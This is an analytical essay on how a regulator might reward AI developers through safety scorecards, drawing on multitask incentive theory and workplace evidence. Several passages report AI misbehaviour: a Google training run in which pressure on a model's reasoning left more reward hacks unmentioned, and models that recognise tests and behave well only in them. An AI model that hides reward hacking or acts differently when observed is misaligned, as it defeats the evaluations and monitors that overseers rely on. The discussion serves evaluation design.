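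Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Defects were rare to begin with, at about 1% of the mistakes workers could have made, so the output of defect-free products still increased. The letter alone raised output by about 9% over the baseline, with no significant rise in defects after controlling for differences between workers. People could evidently work somewhat faster without becoming careless, which suggests that the extra defects under the bonus arose because workers shifted effort away from quality.

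The effect depended on how the firms normally paid their workers. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and defects by 97.0%. Among workers already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7%, and the change in defects was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit. If so, the bonus could have added little effort, and the result does not show that speed and care were independent for these workers. If developers behave similarly, a new reward for a metric would divert the most effort from other work when they had little previous reason to pursue that metric, and less when customers already demanded good scores.

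Earlier studies gave mixed results, and many found little or no loss of unrewarded quality. In experiments in Kenya and India, paying teachers for performance improved the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones. However, Hong and colleagues note that in most earlier studies, the agents knew that the principal could observe the unrewarded work. For example, workers in one of the same Chinese factories had not sacrificed quality for a bonus on a task where managers could observe quality. Stable quality in unrewarded work may therefore mean that the tasks are complements, or only that people expect the work to be checked.

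Nursing homes are closer to AI developers, since the agent is an organisation and the reward comes partly from customers. In 2002 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, began publishing some of the quality measures that its inspectors tracked. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores improved on the published measures and worsened on the unpublished ones. Demand also became sensitive to the published scores. Lu found no evidence that the homes had reduced the resources they put into quality, so they seem to have divided similar resources differently, as one would expect if the tasks were substitutes.

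According to *Multitasking at work*, an IZA World of Labor review of research on incentive pay, the data were insufficient to show whether the reallocation harmed residents. The change could have been an improvement overall if the published measures covered what mattered most to them.

In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that non-profit nursing homes shifted towards the published measures as much as for-profit ones did, although they had fewer citations for deficiencies. The numerical example shows a similar pattern. A developer with a stronger motive of its own does more unmeasured work, but with a γ of 0.5, each extra 0.1 of competing reward still reduces that work by about 0.07 units, as long as the developer is working on both tasks. An AI company with a safety mission might therefore do more unmeasured safety work to begin with and still move just as much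 effort away from it when other work is rewarded.

Effort can also move between periods. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that nursing homes responded strongly to a central inspection on several core aspects of care, but nearly all of these responses disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. The ratings still helped predict which homes were better. A regulator that scores developers on fixed dates could face the same problem if safety work before a test competes with safety work after it.

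When tasks are substitutes, a regulator can shift effort back to the unmeasured task by lowering the reward for the measured one. IZA World of Labor gives the example of doctors in Quebec, who used to earn a fee for each service. When their pay changed to a fixed daily payment plus a partial fee, they provided fewer billable services but spent longer on each.

### Whether AI safety tasks compete

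For AI developers, the evidence is less direct. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers by subject. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Research area | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | 24% |
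| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% |
| Simple demonstrations of deception and similar faults, used to test safety techniques | 1% |
| Risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 0% |
| Making models less dangerous even if they are misaligned | 0% |

The largest share went to work with an obvious commercial use, since training on human feedback also makes a chatbot more helpful. Delaney and colleagues considered how work in each area benefits companies' reputations, regulatory compliance and products. They concluded that companies' incentives to pursue three neglected areas were unlikely to grow much: demonstrations of deception, risks from interacting systems, and designs that are safe by construction.

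This fits the idea that effort goes where it is rewarded, but the count is weak evidence that safety tasks compete. The number of papers is a poor measure of staff or computing power, and companies keep some research secret. Researchers may also avoid an area because they see no promising way to work on it. Delaney and colleagues put each paper only in the category that fitted best, even when several were relevant, so their percentages cannot show how often one piece of work served two aims. The figures also predate the current generation of models by more than two years.

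A more recent sign is that Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap contains no goal for alignment, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. However, the roadmap is meant to cover only some of the company's highest priorities, and the missing goal does not show how many people work on alignment.

Safety tasks are likely to compete in the short run because a company has roughly fixed numbers of engineers and computer chips over a few months. An engineer who spends the week on a permissions test can't spend it on honesty, and a chip that is running one experiment is unavailable for another. Over several years the company can hire people and buy chips, so work on one task takes less away from the rest.

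Safety tasks can also help each other when they share tools and methods. Interpretability research might help a developer find out why a model breaks its permissions, whether it is lying and whether it recognises a test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced several of Gemini's safety properties to a single stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The team tested for unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. Better methods for that stage could improve several metrics at once, although a change that reduced unsafe answers could also increase needless refusals.

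Rewarding one task can improve results on another without moving any staff to it, if a tool helps with both. Consider again the developer with 100 safety staff and the square-root metrics, and suppose the regulator rewards only metric A. Ten people work on B anyway because they believe in it. They achieve 12.6 points on B, and the other 90 earn 75.9 points on A. Now suppose 20 of the 90 could build an interpretability tool that increases everyone else's results by 30% on either task. With the tool, the remaining 70 people earn 87.0 points on A, so the developer builds it. The ten people on B also benefit, and their score rises to 16.4 points.

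Without those ten people, B would stay at zero. The tool makes work on B more productive, but someone still has to leave A to do that work, and the scorecard doesn't reward the move. The developer can also choose which tool to build. If a specialised tool raised results on A by 35% and did nothing for B, it would bring 90.4 points on A, and the developer would prefer it. Complementarity therefore depends partly on the scorecard, because a company that earns nothing from B has no financial reason to make its tools useful for B.

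Two safety aims can conflict even when a developer has plenty of staff, because progress on one may damage the other. A training run at Google gives an analogy, though it concerns how a model responded to pressure in training rather than how a company divided its effort. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, the company analysed an existing small run to estimate the effect of pressure on a model's written reasoning. It looked at *reward hacks*, ways of getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

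During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

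The run was not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the decline.

A developer could face the same conflict between two metrics. If a regulator rewarded it for having fewer shortcuts visible in its models' reasoning, training against that reasoning would be an easy way to improve the score. But that training would also make the reasoning less useful to monitors, so it would be harder to score well on monitorability. In the cost function, C₁₂ would be positive for these two metrics, and hiring more safety staff would not change that. The developer could avoid the conflict by reducing shortcuts another way, such as fixing the training tasks that allow them, but that would probably take more work for each point gained.

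## Adding metrics

A regulator that learns developers are neglecting a safety task can start measuring the task and paying for it. Without a metric, the regulator can encourage the task only by lowering the reward for work that competes with it. But a new metric also changes how much effort developers put into every other task, including tasks that still have no metric, and it makes their payment depend on one more imperfect measurement.

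IZA World of Labor describes a case in which extra measures worked much as intended. An international law firm had paid its partners only for hours billed to clients, which gave them little reason to train junior lawyers or share work with their teams. It then cut the commission for billable hours and added a bonus for other contributions, measured both objectively and subjectively. Partners billed fewer hours, spent significantly more time on other work and passed client work to team members, whose profits rose in the short term. Researchers could not estimate the long-term effect on profits. The firm changed both rewards at once, so the case doesn't show what the added measures would have done alone.

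### How closely rewards match value

*Congruity* is how closely the effort a scorecard rewards matches the effort the regulator values. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. A congruent measure has little distortion, but random errors may still make it risky.

To calculate congruity, let dᵢ be the value to the regulator of one more unit of effort on task i, and let yᵢ be the number of points that this unit adds to the score. Each list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow with one coordinate per task. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, uses a measure that Baker proposed, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

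cos θ = Σ dᵢyᵢ / (√Σdᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²).

The cosine is 1 if the score rewards every task in proportion to its value, and 0 if it rewards only worthless work. If three tasks are equally valuable and the only metric responds to just one of them, the cosine is 0.58. Adding a metric that responds only to the second task raises it to 0.82, and adding one that responds only to the third raises it to 1.

In Budde's model, which builds on work by Feltham and Xie (1994), the agent is risk-neutral and its cost of effort is half the sum of its squared efforts. A scorecard with the best weights then yields a share of the greatest possible gain equal to the squared cosine. One metric therefore yields a third of that gain, two yield two thirds and three yield all of it.

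But what the metrics respond to matters more than how many there are. A single metric that responded equally to all three tasks would also have a cosine of 1. A metric can be useful even if it measures something with no value. Suppose a developer can raise a score by making its model's answers better or longer, and a unit of effort on either adds one point. Only better answers have value, so the squared cosine is 0.5. If the regulator also measures length and subtracts it from the score, only the improvement in quality remains, and the squared cosine rises to 1. OpenAI's length penalty on HealthBench works roughly this way.

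Budde uses this idea to study the *balanced scorecard*, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992 as a management tool that combines financial measures with others such as customer satisfaction. He calls a scorecard balanced if no change in the agent's work can alter one measure without also altering another measure or the principal's objective. A scorecard with only the quality score is not balanced, because padding changes the score without changing the principal's objective. Adding length makes it balanced, because padding changes length too. Budde proves that a balanced scorecard can achieve the best possible outcome, even if it has fewer measures than there are tasks. If none of its measures is redundant, leaving any of them out of the contract makes the best outcome unattainable.

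Budde's result depends on his assumptions about the cost of effort. In his model, work on one task doesn't raise the cost of work on another, and the agent does only rewarded work. An added metric therefore can't draw effort away from unmeasured work. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* extends the congruity index to more general costs and shows that the original version is specific to its setting. If developers have a limited number of people to move between tasks, a regulator needs a model in which more work on one task can mean less work on another.

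### Fewer metrics than dimensions of quality

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, sets out such a model. Its agent is an AI system and its principal is the system's designer, so applying it to a company and a regulator is again an inference. The model starts from five axioms:

1. The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
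3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources.
5. Each tool that the agent can use adds a dimension of quality, and so do many pairs of tools, because the agent has to combine them correctly.

The agent also partly cares about what the principal wants. Let wᵢ be the true value of dimension i, rᵢ the reward that the evaluation attaches to it, and λ, between 0 and 1, the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the evaluation. The agent then behaves as if a covered dimension had weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an uncovered one only (1 − λ)wᵢ. For a developer, 1 − λ would be the share of motivation that comes from the company's own reasons to care about safety, apart from its score.

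The *distortion index* is this effective weight divided by the true value wᵢ. If λ is 0.8, the index is 0.2 for every uncovered dimension and higher for every covered one. Wang and Huang point out that a designer can often calculate the index before deployment. A regulator would first have to estimate λ from how the company behaved with and without the scorecard.

The model's first proposition is that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the principal would choose, and usually puts in less. Because the agent's resources are fixed, it divides its effort according to the relative sizes of the effective weights. Uncovered dimensions have the lowest effective weights relative to their true value, so the agent shifts effort from them to the covered ones. Total value is therefore lower than the same resources could achieve.

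Wang and Huang then argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools. If every pair of tools matters, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator that used three metrics per tool would cover 30 dimensions with 10 tools and 300 with 100, so coverage would fall from 55% to 6%. They conclude that distortion must rise, citing their first proposition. But that proposition only compares the agent's effort with the ideal for a given evaluation. It does not compare a narrower evaluation with a broader one, and broader coverage can make the outcome worse.

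The count of dimensions also depends on the assumption that each metric follows one dimension. An agent with a single overall score can improve in only one direction, so Wang and Huang reject such a score as a solution. But Budde's analysis shows that one direction is enough if it is the right one. The practical difficulty is building an overall score that responds to every kind of safety work in proportion to its value.

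### When another metric lowers total value

Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff and three tasks, A, B and U. The regulator can measure A and B but has no metric for U. If a, b and u people work on the three tasks, the true value of their work is

√a + √b + v√u,

where v is the importance of U compared with either of the others. At first, the score is √a. After the regulator adds a metric for B, it is √a + √b. The developer puts a weight of 0.8 on the score and 0.2 on true value.

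With a metric only for A, the developer maximises √a + 0.2√b + 0.2v√u. The second metric raises the coefficient of √b from 0.2 to 1. The marginal rewards are equal when the staff on each task are proportional to the square of that task's coefficient, which gives the following results.

| Importance of U (v) | Metrics | Staff on A | Staff on B | Staff on U | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 17.3 |
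| 1 | A | 92.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| 1 | A and B | 49.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 15.4 |
| 5 | None | 3.7 | 3.7 | 92.6 | 52.0 |
| 5 | A | 49.0 | 2.0 | 49.0 | 43.4 |
| 5 | A and B | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.4 |

When the three tasks are equally important, the second metric raises true value from 13.5 to 15.4. The number of people working on U falls from 3.7 to 2.0, but most of the people who move to B come from A, which had far too many. A regulator that cared about total value would welcome the change, even though it reduces the unmeasured work.

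When U is five times as important, the second metric lowers true value from 43.4 to 40.4. The developer's own concern for safety had kept 49 people on U, and almost 16 of them now move to B. Their departure lowers the value of the work on U by 6.1, while the value of the work on B rises by only 4.4. In this example, adding the metric lowers true value once v exceeds about 2.6.

The difference is explained by congruity, which is measured by the cosine between the numbers that the developer maximises and the true values. This cosine equals the true value achieved as a share of the most that 100 people could achieve. With v at 5, adding the second metric raises the cosine for the scorecard alone from 0.19 to 0.27, so a regulator that looked only at its scorecard would see an improvement. But the developer also responds to its own motives, which already favoured U, and the cosine for its motives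 and the scorecard combined falls from 0.84 to 0.78.

Part of the harm arises because the reward for B comes on top of the full reward for A. Splitting the original reward equally between the two metrics would raise true value to 47.3, so the effect of an added metric depends heavily on the weights.

This example satisfies the conditions of Wang and Huang's first proposition, and U always gets fewer people than it should. But when v is 5, extending coverage from one task to two increases the loss of value from about 9 to about 12. So distortion does not always rise as coverage falls, and their conclusion about tools depends on a further assumption about the value of the uncovered dimensions.

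A covered dimension can get too much effort even when its distortion index is below 1, because its share of effort depends on how its index compares with the others. Wang and Huang state that an index below 1 means the dimension gets too little effort. Suppose that v is 1, that the scorecard covers only A, and that the reward for A is 10% below its true value. The index for A is then 0.92, but the index for the other two tasks is 0.2, so A gets 91 people when the ideal is 33.

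A developer that cares more about true value gains less from additional metrics. With v at 1 and a weight of 0.2 on true value, the second metric adds 1.9 units of value. With a weight of 0.8, it adds about 0.01, because the developer already divides its staff almost ideally. This conflicts with the paper's further claim that broader coverage and stronger intrinsic motivation each make the other more useful.

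The rows without a scorecard have the highest value only because the model holds the number of safety staff at 100. A developer with no score to pursue then divides its staff exactly as the regulator wants. In practice, one purpose of a scorecard is to bring more people into safety work. With v at 1, the two-metric scorecard does better than none if it increases the safety staff from 100 to at least 127, while the one-metric scorecard would have to increase it to 165. With v at 5, the two-metric scorecard would have to increase it to 165 and the one-metric scorecard to 143.

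### The cost of noisy metrics

Each metric also contains random errors, and if tasks compete for the same effort, errors in one metric lower the best reward rate for all the others. The formula for this effect follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model. Suppose the covered tasks are perfect substitutes, the regulator needs work on all of them, and the errors are independent. The developer divides its effort between the tasks only if they all earn the same reward per unit of effort, α. It then chooses its total effort so that the cost of one more unit, C′, equals α.

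Let p be the value to the regulator of one more unit of effort, divided well between the tasks. A small increase in α raises total effort by 1/C″ for each unit of the increase, where C″ is the rate at which C′ rises with effort. Each extra unit of effort is worth p and costs α, so the gain is (p − α)/C″. The developer's cost of bearing risk is ½rα²Σσᵢ², where r is its risk aversion and σᵢ² is the variance of the error in metric i. The same increase in α raises this cost by rαΣσᵢ². At the best rate, the gain and the added cost are equal:

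(p − α)/C″ = rαΣσᵢ².

Solving for α gives

α = p / (1 + rC″Σσᵢ²).

The sum includes every metric on the scorecard. Suppose p and C″ are 1 and a precise metric for task A adds 0.1 to the denominator. The best rate is then 0.91. If the regulator adds a noisy metric for task B that adds 2.5, the best rate for both tasks falls to 0.28. Holmström finds the same effect in his salesperson example, where the firm has to weaken the incentive for sales as well because reputation is hard to measure. If the tasks were independent, each metric's noise would affect only its own reward.

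A regulator can reduce some of this noise by running more tests. If a model's true rate of misaligned outcomes is 3.4%, a test with 500 runs measures it with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. But if the same 500 runs are split evenly among five metrics, each gets 100, and the standard error for this metric rises to 1.8 points. Dividing a fixed number of runs among n metrics multiplies each measurement's variance by n. The formula adds up n of these variances, so the sum grows with n². The table shows the best rate when p is 1 and a single metric adds 0.5 to the denominator.

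| Number of metrics | Best rate if each metric has a full set of test runs | Best rate if the metrics share one set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

A lower rate means less total effort, so a second metric is worth adding only if it improves how the developer divides that effort. If C″ is constant, the joint gain of the regulator and developer is proportional to p²/(1 + rC″Σσᵢ²). The better division must therefore make each unit of effort about 15% more valuable to justify the second metric. If the two metrics have to share one set of test runs, the required improvement is 41%.

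Published AI results often give little idea of how large their errors are. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A regulator would need such estimates to tell which metrics were precise enough to reward.

### Companies that do not mind risk

One objection is that a large company can absorb random errors in its scores. If the developer is indifferent to risk, r is zero, and the formula gives a rate of p however many noisy metrics the scorecard has. Evidence on pay raises a similar doubt. According to *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), the standard test of the theory is whether incentive pay is lower where conditions are more uncertain, and empirical research had not confirmed that it is.

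Holmstrom and Milgrom reply that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis. Manipulation can play the same role, because an agent that can raise a measure without doing useful work wastes resources on doing so, and wastes more as the reward rises. They note that, with the right manipulation costs, the best incentives are identical to those in the model with random errors.

A simple version shows why. Suppose the developer can add mᵢ points to metric i by manipulation, such as training a model on questions that closely resemble the test, and that this costs mᵢ²/(2kᵢ). A larger kᵢ means that the metric is easier to manipulate. The developer keeps going until another point costs as much as it earns, which happens when mᵢ = αkᵢ. The waste is then ½α²kᵢ. This has the same form as the cost of risk, with kᵢ in place of rσᵢ², so the best rate is

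α = p / (1 + C″Σkᵢ).

When there is one metric and p, C″ and k all equal 1, the best rate is half of p, even though the metric has no random error. Each additional metric that the developer can manipulate lowers the rate further.

This version seems more relevant to AI companies than the one based on risk, and it has different practical implications. More test runs make a score more precise, but they don't stop a developer from preparing its model for the test. Keeping test questions secret would help, as would a metric that detects the manipulation, like the measure of length that corrects for padded answers.

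### Metrics that share a flaw

Another way to add metrics is to measure the same aim in several ways and hope that the errors cancel out. Whether this works depends on Holmström's *informativeness principle*, under which an extra signal is useful in a contract only if it carries information about the agent's action that the existing signals do not. In his example of burglary insurance, a policyholder can take precautions against a break-in but cannot affect how much a burglar damages. Whether a break-in happened then provides all the available information about the precautions, so the policyholder should pay a fixed amount toward the loss, whatever its size.

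The principle limits what a regulator can gain from using several tests with a common error. Suppose each metric has its own independent error with variance 1, and all the metrics share another error with variance 1. A single metric then has a variance of 2. Averaging four metrics reduces the variance to 1.25 and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.01, but adding more can't bring it below 1 because the shared error remains.

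Alignment metrics could share this kind of error if a model can tell tests from real use. The model may then behave better in all its tests, so tests with quite different aims could have the same weakness.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves in 20% of other situations. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If a regulator ran separate tests of honesty, obedience to permissions and sabotage, all three would give the same reassuring result. Their agreement would add almost no evidence beyond the first test, but a check that the model could not distinguish from ordinary use would add a lot.

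The regulator could try to correct for recognition as it corrects for length, by measuring how often a model suspects it is being tested and subtracting points. But if the measurement relied on the model's written reasoning, a developer could improve its score by training the model not to mention its suspicions, which would leave the regulator with less information than before.

Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and describe other weaknesses that recur across AI tests. Test questions may have appeared in models' training data, and the AI systems that grade answers can be unreliable. Metrics that use the same grader would share its mistakes. Many tests also stop distinguishing between the best models. In one analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, the top scores were bunched together to a high or very high degree on 29. The same was true of 43% of benchmarks less than two years old, so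 even a recently extended scorecard may need some of its metrics replaced fairly soon.

One recommendation is to report capability, behaviour and governance separately instead of combining them in one safety score. Separate reports would make it easier to notice when several results depend on the same grader or kind of test. Effort diversion would remain a problem, because a developer that earns money from each metric would still compare the payments.

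### Scorecards in a company and in Chinese cities

*Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams* (Griffith and Neely, 2008) studies a distributor of heating and plumbing products that replaced one performance measure with many. UK branch staff had received a bonus based on their branch's profit. Senior managers worried that this led branches to compete with one another for customers and neglect work with long-term benefits. In August 2002, after nine months of preparation, one division introduced a balanced scorecard. Another division kept the profit bonus and served as a comparison.

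The new scorecard had 17 measures, including customer satisfaction and staff retention. The firm never used the personal development measure because it lacked adequate data. It did use a survey of employee satisfaction, although only 32% of staff had responded in December 2002. Each month, a branch received a green, amber or red grade on each measure, worth 3, 1.5 or 0 points per employee. A point was worth £1 to ordinary staff in 2003, so their largest possible bonus was about 5% of a typical salary.

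Sales rose compared with the other division, but so did costs, and overall profits did not improve, though they did increase in branches with more experienced managers. Interviews with managers suggested that the experienced ones were better at interpreting the many indicators and deciding where extra effort would help most. The scorecard gave little guidance on this because it paid the same for a green grade on every measure. IZA World of Labor takes the large number of measures as a sign that the designers could not agree on a shorter list.

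The study can't isolate the effect of adding metrics, because the firm also took away managers' discretion over bonuses and gave them much more information about their branches. The scheme lasted only two years, so it may have missed some long-term benefits the firm wanted. An AI developer would probably find it easier than a branch manager to work out which metrics offer the best return, but this would help the regulator only if the weights rewarded the right work. At the distributor, experienced managers could use their own judgement about what was good for the branch, and the bonus was small enough that they lost little money by doing so.

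Evidence from Chinese local government shows that a new target can change behaviour substantially when careers depend on it. In late 2005, the central government made cuts in sulphur dioxide emissions the main criterion for evaluating city mayors and Party secretaries. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, found that this significantly reduced emissions. They present slower economic growth as the trade-off. Whether such a shift is desirable depends on what the principal gives up. An AI regulator may be glad if a new metric draws engineers away from product development, but not if it draws them away from more important safety work.

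The effect of an added target may also stop once officials are sure to meet it. Cao, Weng and colleagues, in *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, used daily air quality data from Chinese cities. Officials there had to meet a minimum air quality standard but cared more about economic growth, because their careers largely depended on it. Air quality worsened significantly after a city became certain early on that it would meet its target. It tended to improve when a city was certain to miss its target, so officials did not simply give up.

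## Reweighting the metrics

A regulator that already measures the right tasks can still change the weight on each metric. In the example with tasks A, B and U, the second metric did good or harm depending on the weights. To choose good weights, a regulator has to know how each developer's effort turns into points.

### What the regulator needs to know

To get developers to divide their effort in a particular way, the regulator has to weight each metric in inverse proportion to the points that one more unit of effort would add to it. It has to know those gains at the division it wants, which developers may never have tried.

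The right weights also change as the work does. In the earlier example, a developer with 100 safety staff scores 8√a points on metric A and 4√b on metric B. The regulator judges a model by the product of the two scores, so it wants the staff split evenly, and weights of 1 and 2 achieved that. Suppose the developer then builds a tool that doubles everyone's results on A, so that m_A becomes 16√a. Under the old weights, one more person adds 8/√a weighted points on A and 4/√b on B. These are equal when a is four times b, so 30 people move from B to A, leaving 80 on A and 20 on B.

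| Score on A | Weights on A and B | Staff on A and B | Product of the scores, as a share of the maximum | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8√a | 1 and 2 | 50 and 50 | 100% | $113.1 million |
| 16√a | 1 and 2 | 80 and 20 | 80% | $178.9 million |
| 16√a | 0.5 and 2 | 50 and 50 | 100% | $113.1 million |
| 16√a | 1 and 4 | 50 and 50 | 100% | $226.3 million |

With the old weights, the developer's score on B falls from 28.3 to 17.9, and the regulator pays it $66 million more. The regulator can restore the even split by halving A's weight or doubling B's, because only the ratio of the weights matters while the number of safety staff is fixed. If the developer could move safety staff to product work, the size of the weights would matter too, and halving A's weight might lead it to move some of them.

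The regulator can sometimes work out from the scores how the developer splits its staff. Suppose t people produce a score of k times t to the power p, where k and p are constants. The marginal reward is then p times the payment per person on that metric. If p is the same for both metrics, equal marginal rewards mean equal payments per person, so each metric's share of the payment equals its share of the staff. For example, with the new tool and the old weights, the developer earns $143.1 million on A and $35.8 million on B, the same four-to-one ratio as its staff. A regulator that wanted an even split could keep raising B's weight until the two payments matched.

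This method misleads the regulator if returns diminish at different rates. If p were 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, the developer would have 64 people on A and 36 on B when the payments were equal. When p is the same for both metrics, the regulator could estimate it by changing one weight slightly. Raising B's weight by 10% would raise the ratio of the payment on B to the payment on A by 21% if p is 0.5, and by 159% if p is 0.9. But the estimate would be wrong if the scores also rose for other reasons, such as a more capable model.

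Developers with different skills need different weights. Suppose a second company is good at B and poor at A, so it scores 4√a and 8√b. It needs weights of 2 and 1 to divide its staff evenly, whereas the first company, before it built the tool, needed 1 and 2, so no single pair of weights gives an even split at both. If the regulator uses weights of 1 and 2 for both, the second company puts 94 people on B and 6 on A, and the product of its scores is 753 instead of the 1,600 it would get from an even split. With equal weights, each company puts 80 people on the metric it finds easier, and each product is 1,280.

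The regulator could set separate weights for each company, but it would then pay them different prices for the same improvement. Companies would also have a reason to exaggerate how hard some of their work is. If the second company persuaded the regulator to give it the first company's weights, it would earn $164.9 million instead of $113.1 million. The regulator would soon detect so large a lie from the company's very high score on B, but a smaller exaggeration would be harder to detect.

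### When no weights can work

Even a regulator that knows exactly how effort affects scores may find that no weights produce the work it wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when this happens. In their model, an evaluator sees an agent's scores but not its activities. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, including some the evaluator doesn't want, such as cheating. One activity can raise several scores. The scoring rule can take any form as long as it is *monotone*, meaning that higher scores never reduce the agent's reward and the agent can always gain by raising at least one of them.

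The main example is a student with a test and homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework score alone. Cheating is the quickest way to raise either score, but if the teacher weights the two equally, an hour of study adds 4 points to the total and an hour of cheating adds only 3. If the scores rise linearly with effort, studying earns more as long as each weight is less than twice the other.

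If an hour of study added only 1 point to each score, no weights would help. The student could get the same two points from 20 minutes of cheating on the test and 20 minutes of copying homework, with 20 minutes left to earn more.

In general, an evaluator can get an agent to carry out a set of activities if, and only if, no mix of them has a replacement that takes less effort and scores at least as well on every metric. If such a replacement exists, the agent will switch to it under any monotone rule and use the saved effort to earn more points. If none exists, a theorem from linear programming guarantees that some weights make all the wanted activities earn the same per unit of effort and no other activity earn more, which is the equal-compensation condition. A weighted sum therefore works whenever any monotone rule does, and Kleinberg and Raghavan give an efficient algorithm for finding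 the weights.

Whether suitable weights exist depends only on which activities the evaluator wants, not on how much effort it wants spent on each. If it can get one division of effort between two tasks, it can get any other, though each may need different weights. However, Kleinberg and Raghavan count a division as achieved when it is one of the agent's best choices. With linear metrics there may be many, so the agent may not choose the division the evaluator wants.

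The condition fails most easily when one low-effort activity raises several metrics. Suppose each person working on honesty adds 3 points to an honesty metric, and each person working on permissions adds 3 points to a permissions metric. A third activity, training the model to recognise tests and behave well in them, adds 2 points per person to each metric. (Kleinberg and Raghavan use the same rates in an abstract example.) If the developer splits 100 people evenly between honesty and permissions, it gets 150 points on each metric. But 75 people training the model for tests could achieve the same scores, and the other 25 could raise them further.

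| Weights on honesty and permissions | Reward per person for honesty work | Reward per person for permissions work | Reward per person for test training | Where the staff go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Test training |
| 3 and 1 | 9 | 3 | 8 | Honesty |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 | Permissions |

The regulator can get real work on honesty or on permissions by weighting one more than twice as heavily as the other, but it cannot get both. A more complicated monotone rule would not get both either, so the regulator has to change the metrics. If it used tests that were harder for models to recognise, and test training then added only 1 point to each metric, either kind of real work would add 3 points to the total score under equal weights, and test training would add 2.

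This example may be too pessimistic about some kinds of gaming. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, any diminishing returns depend on the total effort behind a score, so gaming never stops raising the score sooner than real work does. In practice, a trick for passing tests might raise the score quickly and then stop helping. A developer would probably use the trick first, but would then have a reason to do the real work.

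A committee that settles a dispute over weights by averaging its members' proposals could end up with weights worse than any of them proposed. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe two sets of weights that each lead an agent to do only wanted work, but whose average leads it to do some unwanted work.

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that all agents turn effort into scores at the same rates. Alon, Dobson and colleagues drop this assumption in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020), but they require everyone to face the same rule because they consider that fair. In their example, a unit of study adds 4 points to the first student's test score and p points to their homework score, while a unit of cheating adds 9 points to the homework score alone. For the second student, the effects on the two scores are swapped.

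If p is 6, equal weights make study worth 10 points and cheating worth 9, so both students study. If p is 4, equal weights make study worth only 8, less than cheating. Putting more weight on the test would stop the first student from cheating on the homework but give the second more reason to cheat on the test. No weights therefore work for both students, but a rule that counts only the lower score does. If p is 1, no monotone rule works. Alon and colleagues also construct cases, with any number of agents, in which no weights can get more than one agent to do the wanted work, but a more complicated rule gets all of them to do it. A regulator of several AI companies, each with its own easy way to raise a score, could be in a similar position.

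### How far new weights moved lawyers' time

The law firm that stopped paying its partners only for billable hours shows how much a change in weights can achieve. Until June 2007, according to *Incentives for Lawyers* (Bartel, Cardiff-Hicks and Shaw, 2017), the senior lawyers who led teams received between 30% and 50% of the client revenue from the hours they billed. The firm cut this share to 15% and introduced a leadership bonus, phasing in the new plan over about six months. The bonus gave a weight of 25% each to commercial and financial performance, 20% to training and managing junior lawyers, and 15% each to building the firm's image and helping to run the firm. The firm also raised salaries, and the leaders' total pay did not change significantly.

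Bartel and colleagues followed 131 team leaders from 2005 to 2010. After the change, the leaders' non-billable time rose by 7.0 hours a month, or 33%. Their billable time fell by 7.6 hours (statistically significant only at the 10% level), and their total hours stayed about the same. The junior lawyers in their teams each billed 9.2 more hours a month, or 7%.

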